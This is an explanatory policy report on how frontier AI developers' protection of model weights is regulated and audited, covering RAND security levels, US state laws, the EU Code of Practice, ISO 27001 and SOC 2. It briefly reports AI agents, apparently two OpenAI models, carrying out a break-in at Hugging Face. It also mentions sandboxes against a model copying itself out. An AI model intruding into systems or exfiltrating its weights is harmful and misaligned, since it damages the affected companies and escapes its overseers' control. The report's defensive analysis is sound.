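# Auditing frontier AI developers' information security against prescribed control standards

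## What does a security audit check, and what would it protect here?

In a security audit, an outside person or firm compares a company's safeguards with a written set of requirements and reports the result. Cloud providers, payment companies and defence contractors routinely buy these audits, often because a customer or government agency won't sign a contract without one. The best-known regimes are ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security; SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's safeguards; and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. All three predate the current generation of AI models.

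Governments have begun to require frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, to protect those models from theft. Someone then has to check that they do. Using existing audits would probably be quicker than creating new ones, but they only help if passing one is decent evidence that the developer's security would stop a thief.

### What a thief would be after

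A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The American research organisation RAND (2024) argued for guarding them in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report whose terms later work has largely adopted. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense, and doesn't have to collect the data or work out the algorithmic improvements, because the weights already incorporate the results. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, its structure before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

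Other secrets transfer less completely than the weights, which are the finished product. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training method is valuable only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out.

Stolen weights can also be used without the developer's supervision. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a user. Someone with a private copy can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and nobody can recall the copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes both points about models that developers publish deliberately, and notes that stolen weights would pose similar risks, potentially with none of the mitigations.

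A developer cannot run a model while keeping its weights encrypted on a disconnected machine. To answer a customer, the chips need the weights in working memory, on machines that take requests from the internet at all hours. RAND identified five environments that need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installations where another organisation runs the model itself. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but not during computation. That requires confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data even from the machine's operator. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next step to take, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still ranks protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the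 hardest problems in AI security.

Frontier weights run to terabytes, which gives the defender one natural advantage. For illustration, if hardware caps the outward flow of data at one megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte model takes about 23 days, which gives someone a chance to notice. Experts disagreed about this idea too. Some told RAND that such caps are extremely useful and cost little, while others said that they do not work and would badly hurt legitimate use.

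### Attackers, routes and levels

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for instance through an unpatched flaw;
- compromising existing credentials;
- undermining the access control system itself;
- bypassing that system altogether, for instance by finding a less protected copy;
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers;
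- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or signals that leak from equipment;
- unauthorised physical access, up to armed break-in;
- supply chain attacks, through vendors or borrowed code;
- human intelligence, meaning bribes, extortion or a planted job applicant.

Only 15 of the 38 attack vectors belong to the first four categories, which are what most people mean by hacking. A vector was listed if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because each can be an independent path to the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that an actual operation will typically chain several vectors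 together.

The same framework sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. Five cumulative Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes one to one. Each level has a definition, which is a claim about which attackers the system would stop, and a benchmark, which is a list of the measures experts considered the minimum for making that claim.

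| Level | Whom it claims to stop | Resources behind one such operation | Some measures the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Probably stops amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Probably stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside reviews |
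| SL3 | Probably stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying, an insider threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Probably stops most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state infrastructure and legal cover | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
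| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

The wording is weaker for SL5 than for the first four levels, at which the system "can likely" thwart the attacker. For SL5, someone "could plausibly" claim that it does. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies, though a first draft of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now exists. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but said this was one person's estimate.

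RAND relied on expert judgement to match security measures to attackers. It interviewed 32 people, including government security staff and employees of frontier developers, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack vector would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with SL1 protection. RAND then generally assigned measures against a vector to the lowest security level whose corresponding attackers scored above 1 on it. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weakest classes of attacker and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that plans only against criminals could reasonably ignore those eight.

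### The record so far

RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. A Meta model leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French developer Mistral leaked in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. These findings are consistent if a leak doesn't count as theft, though the distinction hardly matters to a developer trying to keep a model private.

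Two intrusions in 2026 are relevant to this question. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, described the first in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In July, an autonomous AI agent system carried out the entire break-in and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. The breach was serious, but the disclosed losses did not include model weights.

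The second case, Fireworks AI, comes closer. The company, which runs and trains models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October. In the first, intruders obtained customers' stored secrets, the digital keys that let people and programs into other systems. In the second, they entered through a third-party cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, then moved to its development machines and ran their own job there. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the attack to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group and describes part of the loss only as datasets and "other AI-related data". 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that the loss included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*,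 also lists model weights among the affected data.

The statement from December 2025 now needs a qualification, because a public report describes criminals reaching unreleased weights. Those weights came from customers' half-trained models, not a frontier developer's best system. 杨 calls them both "accessed" and "leaked", which leaves it unclear whether the intruders obtained a usable copy. By the same account, the intruders wanted access tokens to resell, so they probably reached the weights incidentally.

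A developer could secure its weight files perfectly and still lose capabilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. RAND includes distillation among the 38 vectors. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA said that six China-based firms had used it on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

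We can infer little from this about theft by states. Most campaigns by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. If a state had already taken a frontier model, there would probably be no public record of it.

### The auditor's terms

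Auditors work with controls, which are specific technical, physical or organisational safeguards whose presence someone can check. Examples are a guard at the data centre and a rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights. A control catalogue is a published list of possible controls. The main American catalogue, SP 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains far more controls than any one system needs. A baseline is the set of controls from a catalogue that a class of systems must have. An overlay adapts a catalogue or baseline to a special use by adding controls, values or guidance.

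For model weights, the baseline might already restrict access to sensitive files, and the overlay might add that no more than twenty named people may read the weights. Choosing the number would be difficult. Some experts in RAND's study insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

The assessor is the outside person or firm that checks the controls and reports on them. A company that signs its own statement that it meets a requirement is making a self-attestation, which doesn't require an assessor. The scope of an audit is the set of systems, sites and staff it covers, and the assessor examines nothing outside it. The intruders in the Fireworks breach, for example, used development machines. An audit of only the company's customer-facing service could have been thorough and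 accurate without examining those machines.

Requirements with the same aim, such as limiting who can copy a model's weights, can take different forms, and the form changes what an assessor has to do.

- A prescriptive requirement names the safeguard: two authorised people must approve each copy, each using a hardware security key. The assessor compares the system with the rule.
- An outcome-based requirement names the result and leaves the means to the company: no single employee can take a copy of the weights off the company's servers. Now the assessor has to think about every route by which an employee might do it.
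- A risk-informed requirement tells the company to work out who might copy the weights and what harm would follow, and to restrict access in proportion. The assessor reviews the company's reasoning as well as its safeguards, and two companies with quite different safeguards may both pass.

RAND warned that flexible frameworks let companies reach very different conclusions about how much security is enough, while rigid ones can lead companies to focus on the checklist instead of their actual weak spots.

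### From a working control to a failed theft

An assessor can establish that the two-person rule exists by reading the policy and inspecting the settings of the system that releases copies, but this only shows that the rule was in place on the day of the inspection. To establish that it operated over a period, such as a year, the assessor samples copies from the log and checks that each was approved by two people who had the authority at the time. This is much better evidence, because many written rules lapse in practice.

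Sampling more log entries would not show whether the rule would stop a given attacker, because the log contains only the copies that went through the approval system. An intruder who steals an administrator's credentials and reads the file straight from storage, or who finds a second copy on a research cluster, makes no request and so leaves nothing in the records the assessor samples. If an intelligence service has bribed or threatened both approvers, the log entry will show two proper approvals. In each case the assessor could truthfully report that the control worked all year.

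RAND defines its security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop, while most of its benchmark measures are controls that an assessor could confirm are in place and working. A company might implement the entire SL3 list and show a year of clean records, but that alone wouldn't establish that a crime syndicate would fail. RAND warned that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but a checklist cannot resolve their disagreement about SL4 and SL5, where some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

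Some of the evidence about attackers has to come from people trying to extract the weights. The benchmarks call for more of this at each level: outside reviews at SL2, an elite external red team (testers who imitate a real attacker) with access to design and code at SL3, and deliberate attempts to extract the weights at SL4. If a red team fails, that is evidence mainly about attackers with similar resources. Ten skilled people working for a few months are a fair stand-in for OC3 but a poor one for a thousand people with a billion dollars and several years.

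## What does the law require developers to do to protect model weights?

Four laws now deal with the security of model weights: three US state laws and the EU AI Act. California passed the first state law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* then adopted most of its wording. The EU AI Act sets a general duty, and a voluntary code of practice spells out one way to meet it.

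| Law | Whom it covers | Duty concerning weights | Does it name controls? | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a plan for securing unreleased weights, and comply with it | No | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same, but the plan must be "in detail" | No, though a state office can issue rules | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
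| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (from January 2027; plan and audit from January 2028) | The same as California | The same as California | No | Yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Yes, in the voluntary Code, with substitutions allowed | The Commission can investigate; the Code calls for outside security reviews only if in-house expertise is inadequate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

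### The clause that three states share

The state laws place the duty to protect weights on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total. A very capable model trained with less computation falls outside the definition, and this particular duty doesn't apply to a start-up with a frontier model but little revenue. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to change these definitions.

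Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics the framework must address. The seventh is cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. New York and Illinois use the same words.

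The clause requires the developer to describe its practices and then follow them. It doesn't mention a class of attacker or name any safeguard, such as encryption or a limit on how many people have access, so it is not a prescriptive requirement. It is hardly outcome-based either, because the developer doesn't have to reach any particular level of protection.

None of the three laws defines "unreleased". The sensible reading is that weights are unreleased until the developer publishes them, so the clause covers a model that customers can use only over the internet. A developer could argue that the clause covers only models not yet on sale. That reading would exclude the copies of the weights on public-facing servers, which are some of the most exposed.

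### Holding a developer to its own plan

SB 53 makes a company's description of its own practices legally binding. The developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, and the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each failure to comply. If the framework says that two people must approve every copy of the weights and an engineer makes copies alone, the developer has broken the law, even though no statute mentions two-person approval. If the developer had promised only to follow good industry practice on access, the Attorney General would struggle to prove a violation from the same facts. Cautious company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the promises vague.

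The developer can also change its framework. It has to review the framework at least once a year, and after a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act sets no minimum for the revised practices. A company that found two-person approval too slow could drop it, explain why, and still comply with the act.

Outsiders may not see much of the security section. SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity, provided it describes the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. This is reasonable, since a detailed public account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. But the law gives no agency a routine right to read the full version or inspect the systems it describes.

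Evidence of a violation would probably have to come from inside the company. The act protects employees who report violations to the Attorney General if they are responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, which probably includes some of the people who guard the weights. It also forbids developers from making materially false statements about their compliance with the framework, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith.

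SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but under the definition in AGORA's copy of the act, the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Incident reports will therefore be of limited help, because a developer would have no duty under the act to tell California that a spy had copied a frontier model if nobody was hurt. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days, but have the same condition about death or injury.

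An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped this requirement before passing the bill. A California Legislature floor analysis, written after amendments of 5 September 2025, lists published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections among the bill's main provisions. The enacted law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations. This is much weaker than an audit requirement because the developer decides how much the third parties do.

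*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argued that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards, possibly including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. It pointed to New York's RAISE Act, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections in the version the legislature originally passed.

New York's governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, then signed the amended text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment repealed the original article and adopted California's approach, which requires developers to publish a plan and follow it rather than to have reasonable protections.

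Besides setting a shorter reporting deadline and a higher penalty for repeat violations than California, New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. The New York State Legislature also created an office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules implementing the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could probably use this power to decide how much detail is enough. It is less clear whether the office could prescribe safeguards for weights, because the examples in the act all concern sharing information.

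### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the section of the act that contains the framework duty. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Since the framework duty includes complying with the framework, the audit also covers whatever the developer has promised in it about protecting its weights. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to impose such a requirement, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent in California or New York.

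The framework duty starts on the same day, so the first audits under the act are more than a year away. Failing to have an audit is itself a violation. Illinois will accept compliance with a designated federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own.

The rules on independence are fairly strong. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including the full text of anything the developer redacted for publication. But the developer can require the auditor to read the documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies.

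The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given named senior staff real authority over implementation. The report must also describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor used, and the lead auditor must sign it.

The Illinois act is much less detailed on security expertise. It requires auditors to show competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but does not mention information security. A firm that is good at testing models for dangerous answers might therefore qualify without having anyone on its staff with experience breaking into networks. The act gives auditors access to "materials" but no express right to examine live systems or attempt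 an attack. It also requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without identifying any.

State officials may not see the security findings either. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for the report, the developer may still redact it. Yet the act also exempts any unredacted report they hold from freedom of information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

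### The EU's security goal and its list of mitigations

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The computing threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of the American one. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's security provisions assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years.

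"Adequate" gives an auditor little to measure. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of three chapters in the 2025 Code of Practice, is much more specific. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

A signatory first writes a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers that its security should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors", and it must reflect the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models. The Code doesn't mention foreign intelligence services here, although a frontier developer would have trouble arguing that it expects no interest from them. The Code also doesn't tie the goal to one of RAND's Security Levels, but a goal limited to criminals and insiders would be roughly SL3.

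The signatory then implements the mitigations in an appendix. Some are ordinary office security, such as multifactor authentication, software updates and filters for suspicious email. The measures aimed at unreleased weights include:

- a secure registry of every device and location that stores them;
- access management on those devices, with alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device;
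- encryption in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security and the keys in a dedicated security chip;
- decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep its contents;
- confidential computing "as appropriate";
- restricted access to data centres, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices;
- explicit authorisation of each person and program with access, which the company rechecks at least every six months;
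- security reviews of any software interface to the weights, and hardening such as limits on the rate of output;
- a limit on the number of people who can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface;
- background checks on staff and contractors who have or might get access;
- sandboxes, meaning isolated environments, to stop a model from copying itself out.

Each measure has an objective. The registry, for instance, is meant to make the company accountable for every stored copy. A signatory that departs from a listed measure must adopt another that achieves the same objective. The appendix therefore combines prescriptive and outcome-based requirements. Signatories may also phase in the required protections as their models become more capable.

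Some of the Code's items are close to what an assessor needs. For example, an assessor can check whether a registry exists and matches the machines. Other items leave difficult details unspecified. The Code tells companies to limit how many people have direct access but gives no number, and RAND's experts could not agree on one. It also includes confidential computing, which RAND placed at SL4, but lets the company decide when it is appropriate.

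The provision for outside review is weaker still. Signatories must obtain assurance that their mitigations meet the Security Goal, but the Code calls for independent external validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The company makes that judgement first, and a developer with a large security team will presumably find its own expertise adequate. The Code also calls for frequent red-teaming as appropriate, but the testers don't have to come from outside. Its other measures include bug bounties, integrity tests of staff, and continuous detection tools on all networks and devices.

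The European Commission accepted a much stricter rule for evaluating what models can do than for securing them. A signatory must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one that has already qualified as safe, or a proper search fails to find anyone qualified. The security commitment has no comparable rule, and it exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

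### What the EU regulator can see and do

European officials should at least receive more information than American ones. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must state the signatory's Security Goal, list all the security mitigations it has implemented and explain how they meet the goal. It must also justify any substitutions, include available external security reviews as far as confidentiality allows, and describe how far the mitigations align with international standards or with guidance such as RAND's report on model weights. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. If someone exfiltrates the weights, the signatory must report it within five days of becoming aware of it, whether or not anybody has been hurt.

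The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be €300 million, about a hundred times the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. For models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, the rules become enforceable in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

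The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It has limited capacity to follow them up. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), whereas the chairs of the Code's drafting group had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. Thirty-six people could probably read the security sections of a dozen reports, but they seem unlikely to be able to inspect a dozen companies' data centres and access logs as well, because they also have to evaluate the models.

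The Commission will therefore depend on others for information. It has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a model to complain about its provider, including about cybersecurity. Informal disclosure worked badly in July, according to 高. OpenAI confirmed that two of its own models had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

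### Could an auditor return a fail?

No current law specifies a class of attacker that every developer must be able to stop, so an auditor can't fail a company for not meeting such a standard. Under the Illinois act, however, an auditor could fail a company for not following its own framework. For example, if the framework limits access to model weights to twenty named people but the system grants it to forty, the auditor must report the deviation if it is material.

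Passing the audit would therefore show little about how secure a developer is. Two developers could both pass with very different levels of security, and the one that promised more would be more likely to fail. The act requires the auditor to assess compliance and recommend better ways of ensuring it, but not to assess whether the plan would protect the weights if the company followed it perfectly.

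The EU Code comes closer to a common standard. An assessor could use its appendix today to mark many of the measures as present or absent. An overall verdict would take much more judgement, because the assessor would have to decide whether each substitute measure achieves its objective, whether the company was right to consider confidential computing inappropriate for now, and whether the measures together meet a Security Goal that the company set for itself. Competent assessors could easily disagree about all of these. The Code requires a signatory to hire an assessor only if the signatory admits that its own expertise is inadequate.

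A developer subject to both regimes could fill part of this gap without new legislation by writing the EU measures into its published framework, because the Illinois auditor would then have to check that it was following them. The measures would fit in the part of the framework where state laws require a developer to describe how it incorporates international standards and industry best practices. But no state requires a company to adopt the European list, and the penalty for breaking its own framework gives a developer a reason not to do so voluntarily. A more modest framework might promise to maintain an ISO 27001 certificate or obtain a SOC 2 report each year, in which case the Illinois auditor would mostly be checking that another auditor had completed a review.

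## How do ISO 27001 and SOC 2 audits work?

A developer that promises to keep an ISO 27001 certificate commits to running a management system for its security. If it promises a yearly SOC 2 report instead, it must describe one of its systems and let an accounting firm test the safeguards in that description. Neither promise commits the developer to any particular protection for model weights. How the weights are protected depends mostly on choices the developer makes before the audit begins.

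### What goes into an ISO 27001 system

ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, publishes the current edition of ISO 27001 jointly with a sister body, the IEC. Its subject is the "information security management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which a company decides what to protect and checks whether it is doing so. The requirements are deliberately generic, so that a hospital or a chip factory can use them as well as an AI company. A company that claims to conform can't leave out any of the core requirements, which take it through roughly these steps:

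1. The company sets the scope and writes it down, after considering what customers and regulators expect and where its work depends on other organisations.
2. It decides how to assess risks, including which risks it is willing to accept.
3. It identifies what could go wrong with the information in scope, estimates the consequences and likelihood, and gives each risk an owner.
4. It decides how to treat each risk and which controls that takes. It can design the controls itself or borrow them from any source.
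5. It compares its controls with Annex A, a reference list at the end of the standard, to make sure it hasn't overlooked anything necessary.
6. It writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it needs, why it needs them and whether each is in place. If it leaves out a control from Annex A, it has to justify that here.
7. The risk owners approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

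Annex A now has 93 controls, down from 114 in the 2013 edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. In LMSoft's copy, 37 are organisational, 8 concern people, 14 are physical and 34 are technological. Most are a single sentence. Control 8.12 requires measures against data leakage on systems that handle sensitive information, but doesn't specify them. Control 8.24 requires the company to define and implement rules for using encryption. A developer could satisfy it whether its rules cover weights only in storage or also during computation.

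The company's freedom to accept risks matters even more than the loose wording. Suppose a developer concludes that theft by a foreign intelligence service would be very damaging, but that it is unlikely and would cost too much to prevent. The developer can accept that risk and still be certified, because ISO's (2024) rules for certifiers list keeping a risk "by informed choice" among the legitimate treatments. It must record the decision, and a named owner must approve it. A regulator with access to the file could therefore see which attackers the company had decided not to defend against, which most published frameworks are unlikely to reveal.

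### How a company gets and keeps the certificate

In an ISO 27001 audit, the company hires a certification body, or certifier, which employs the assessor. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary of the general rules for certifiers by the accreditation body IAS, divides the initial audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they visit the company, interview staff, watch people work and read records to check whether the system operates as the documents say and is effective.

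Auditors record a nonconformity when the company doesn't meet a requirement. The certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity before it issues a certificate. If it can't verify this within six months, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, a plan to correct it is enough. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to issue the certificate.

The audit cycle normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers matters such as earlier nonconformities and recent changes but need not cover the whole system. In the third year it does a renewal audit. The company agrees the dates in advance, can object to particular auditors and usually provides a guide for each one. The certifier can also come at short notice or unannounced, for example to investigate a complaint. These arrangements suit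 a company that wants to find its own weaknesses, but the advance notice would give a dishonest company plenty of time to hide problems.

A company that fails part of an audit doesn't always lose its certificate, because the certifier can reduce the scope to exclude the parts that failed. A developer whose research cluster didn't meet the requirements might keep a valid certificate for everything else. Anyone relying on the certificate would have to notice that the scope had changed.

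Certifiers base the length of an audit partly on the number of people doing the work being audited. European Accreditation's *Question 48.6 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* gives an example in which 49 technicians with identical tasks count as seven. Seven is the square root of 49, and this is the largest reduction the rules allow. According to IAS, the other factors include complexity and risk, so a certifier can justify a longer audit. But headcount is an odd starting point for auditing the security of model weights, since a thief gains just as much by stealing them from a developer with few employees.

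Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. ANAB, an accreditation body in the United States, gave its certifiers until 31 March 2026 to adopt the 2024 rules, according to ANSI. Since January 2026 a single organisation, Global ACI, has managed the arrangements by which countries recognise one another's accreditations, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. The rules cover independence and competence. The previous edition (ISO, 2015) barred certifiers from carrying out a client's internal security reviews and required the audit team, though not every member, to have technical knowledge of the client's activity. Accreditation is a reason to trust that the certifier followed the procedure properly, but it doesn't add to what the client has to protect.

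A certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit", according to the IAS summary. The auditors consider whether the management system can keep the company within the law, but they don't certify that the company has obeyed it.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A SOC 2 audit produces a long report rather than a certificate. The audit usually covers a system that a company uses to provide a service to others, so it can easily exclude a research cluster that serves no customers.

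The auditor judges the system against the Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) allows an examination to cover a whole organisation or part of it, such as a division. The company also chooses which categories to include. ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), for a British hosting company, covers security alone, whereas ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024) also covers availability and confidentiality.

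The SOC 2 criteria are outcome-based requirements. They do not define the controls, as Colby (2023) points out in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*. The AICPA attaches "points of focus" to the criteria as guidance, but a company's controls don't have to address every one, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*.

Management therefore describes the system and its boundaries, following separate AICPA criteria for descriptions, and lists its own controls against each Trust Services criterion. It then signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls are suitable. The auditor tests these claims and gives an opinion on them. The ANS report states that the company is responsible for selecting the criteria, stating the controls and identifying the risks. The report's list of security controls, with the auditor's tests, takes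 up more than 120 pages.

A Type 1 SOC 2 report describes the system on a given date, and the auditor's opinion covers only the description and the design of the controls. A Type 2 report covers a period, which for ANS was the year to 31 July 2025, and the auditor also tests whether the controls worked during that period. *What you need to know about the auditor opinion in SOC 2*, a guide by the accounting firm Keiter, gives an example of a design failure. An employee regularly reviews a list of people with access to a system, but whoever programmed the list left out vendors. The employee could do every review on time and never see a vendor's account.

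A SOC 2 audit can end in a clean, qualified or adverse opinion, or in a disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no opinion (Keiter, *Types of Audit Opinions in SOC 2 Reports*). The Illinois Office of the Auditor General (2022) published an adverse opinion on the state's computer hosting service. One finding was that the description of the system was inaccurate. Three years later the service received a qualified opinion, and officials promised the Office that they would refine how people get access and review physical access on schedule.

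A SOC 2 report can have a clean opinion even if some tests failed. The auditor lists failed tests as exceptions, then decides whether they are serious enough to change the opinion, which only has to hold "in all material respects". ANS received a clean opinion, yet its report includes a section of management's responses to exceptions. The auditor did not check those responses. A regulator would probably want to know about any exception concerning access to model weights, even if the opinion was clean, so it would need the full report. Access to SOC 2 reports is restricted, but regulators who understand the system are allowed to read them.

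Another thing to look for is whether the audit covers subcontractors. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that management can include a subcontractor's controls in the examination or carve them out. ANS carved out Microsoft Azure, which hosts part of its service, so its auditor assumed that Azure had suitable controls and did not evaluate them. A developer that rents its computers could also carve out the provider, leaving the physical security of the machines that hold its weights to another company's report. The second Fireworks breach began at such a provider.

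The AICPA also offers an examination called SOC for Cybersecurity, which normally covers the whole organisation and includes controls that third parties operate. This scope is closer to what a government would want, although a company can narrow it too, but the report is less detailed because it doesn't include the list of tests and results found in a Type 2 SOC 2 report.

### One store of model weights, two sets of paperwork

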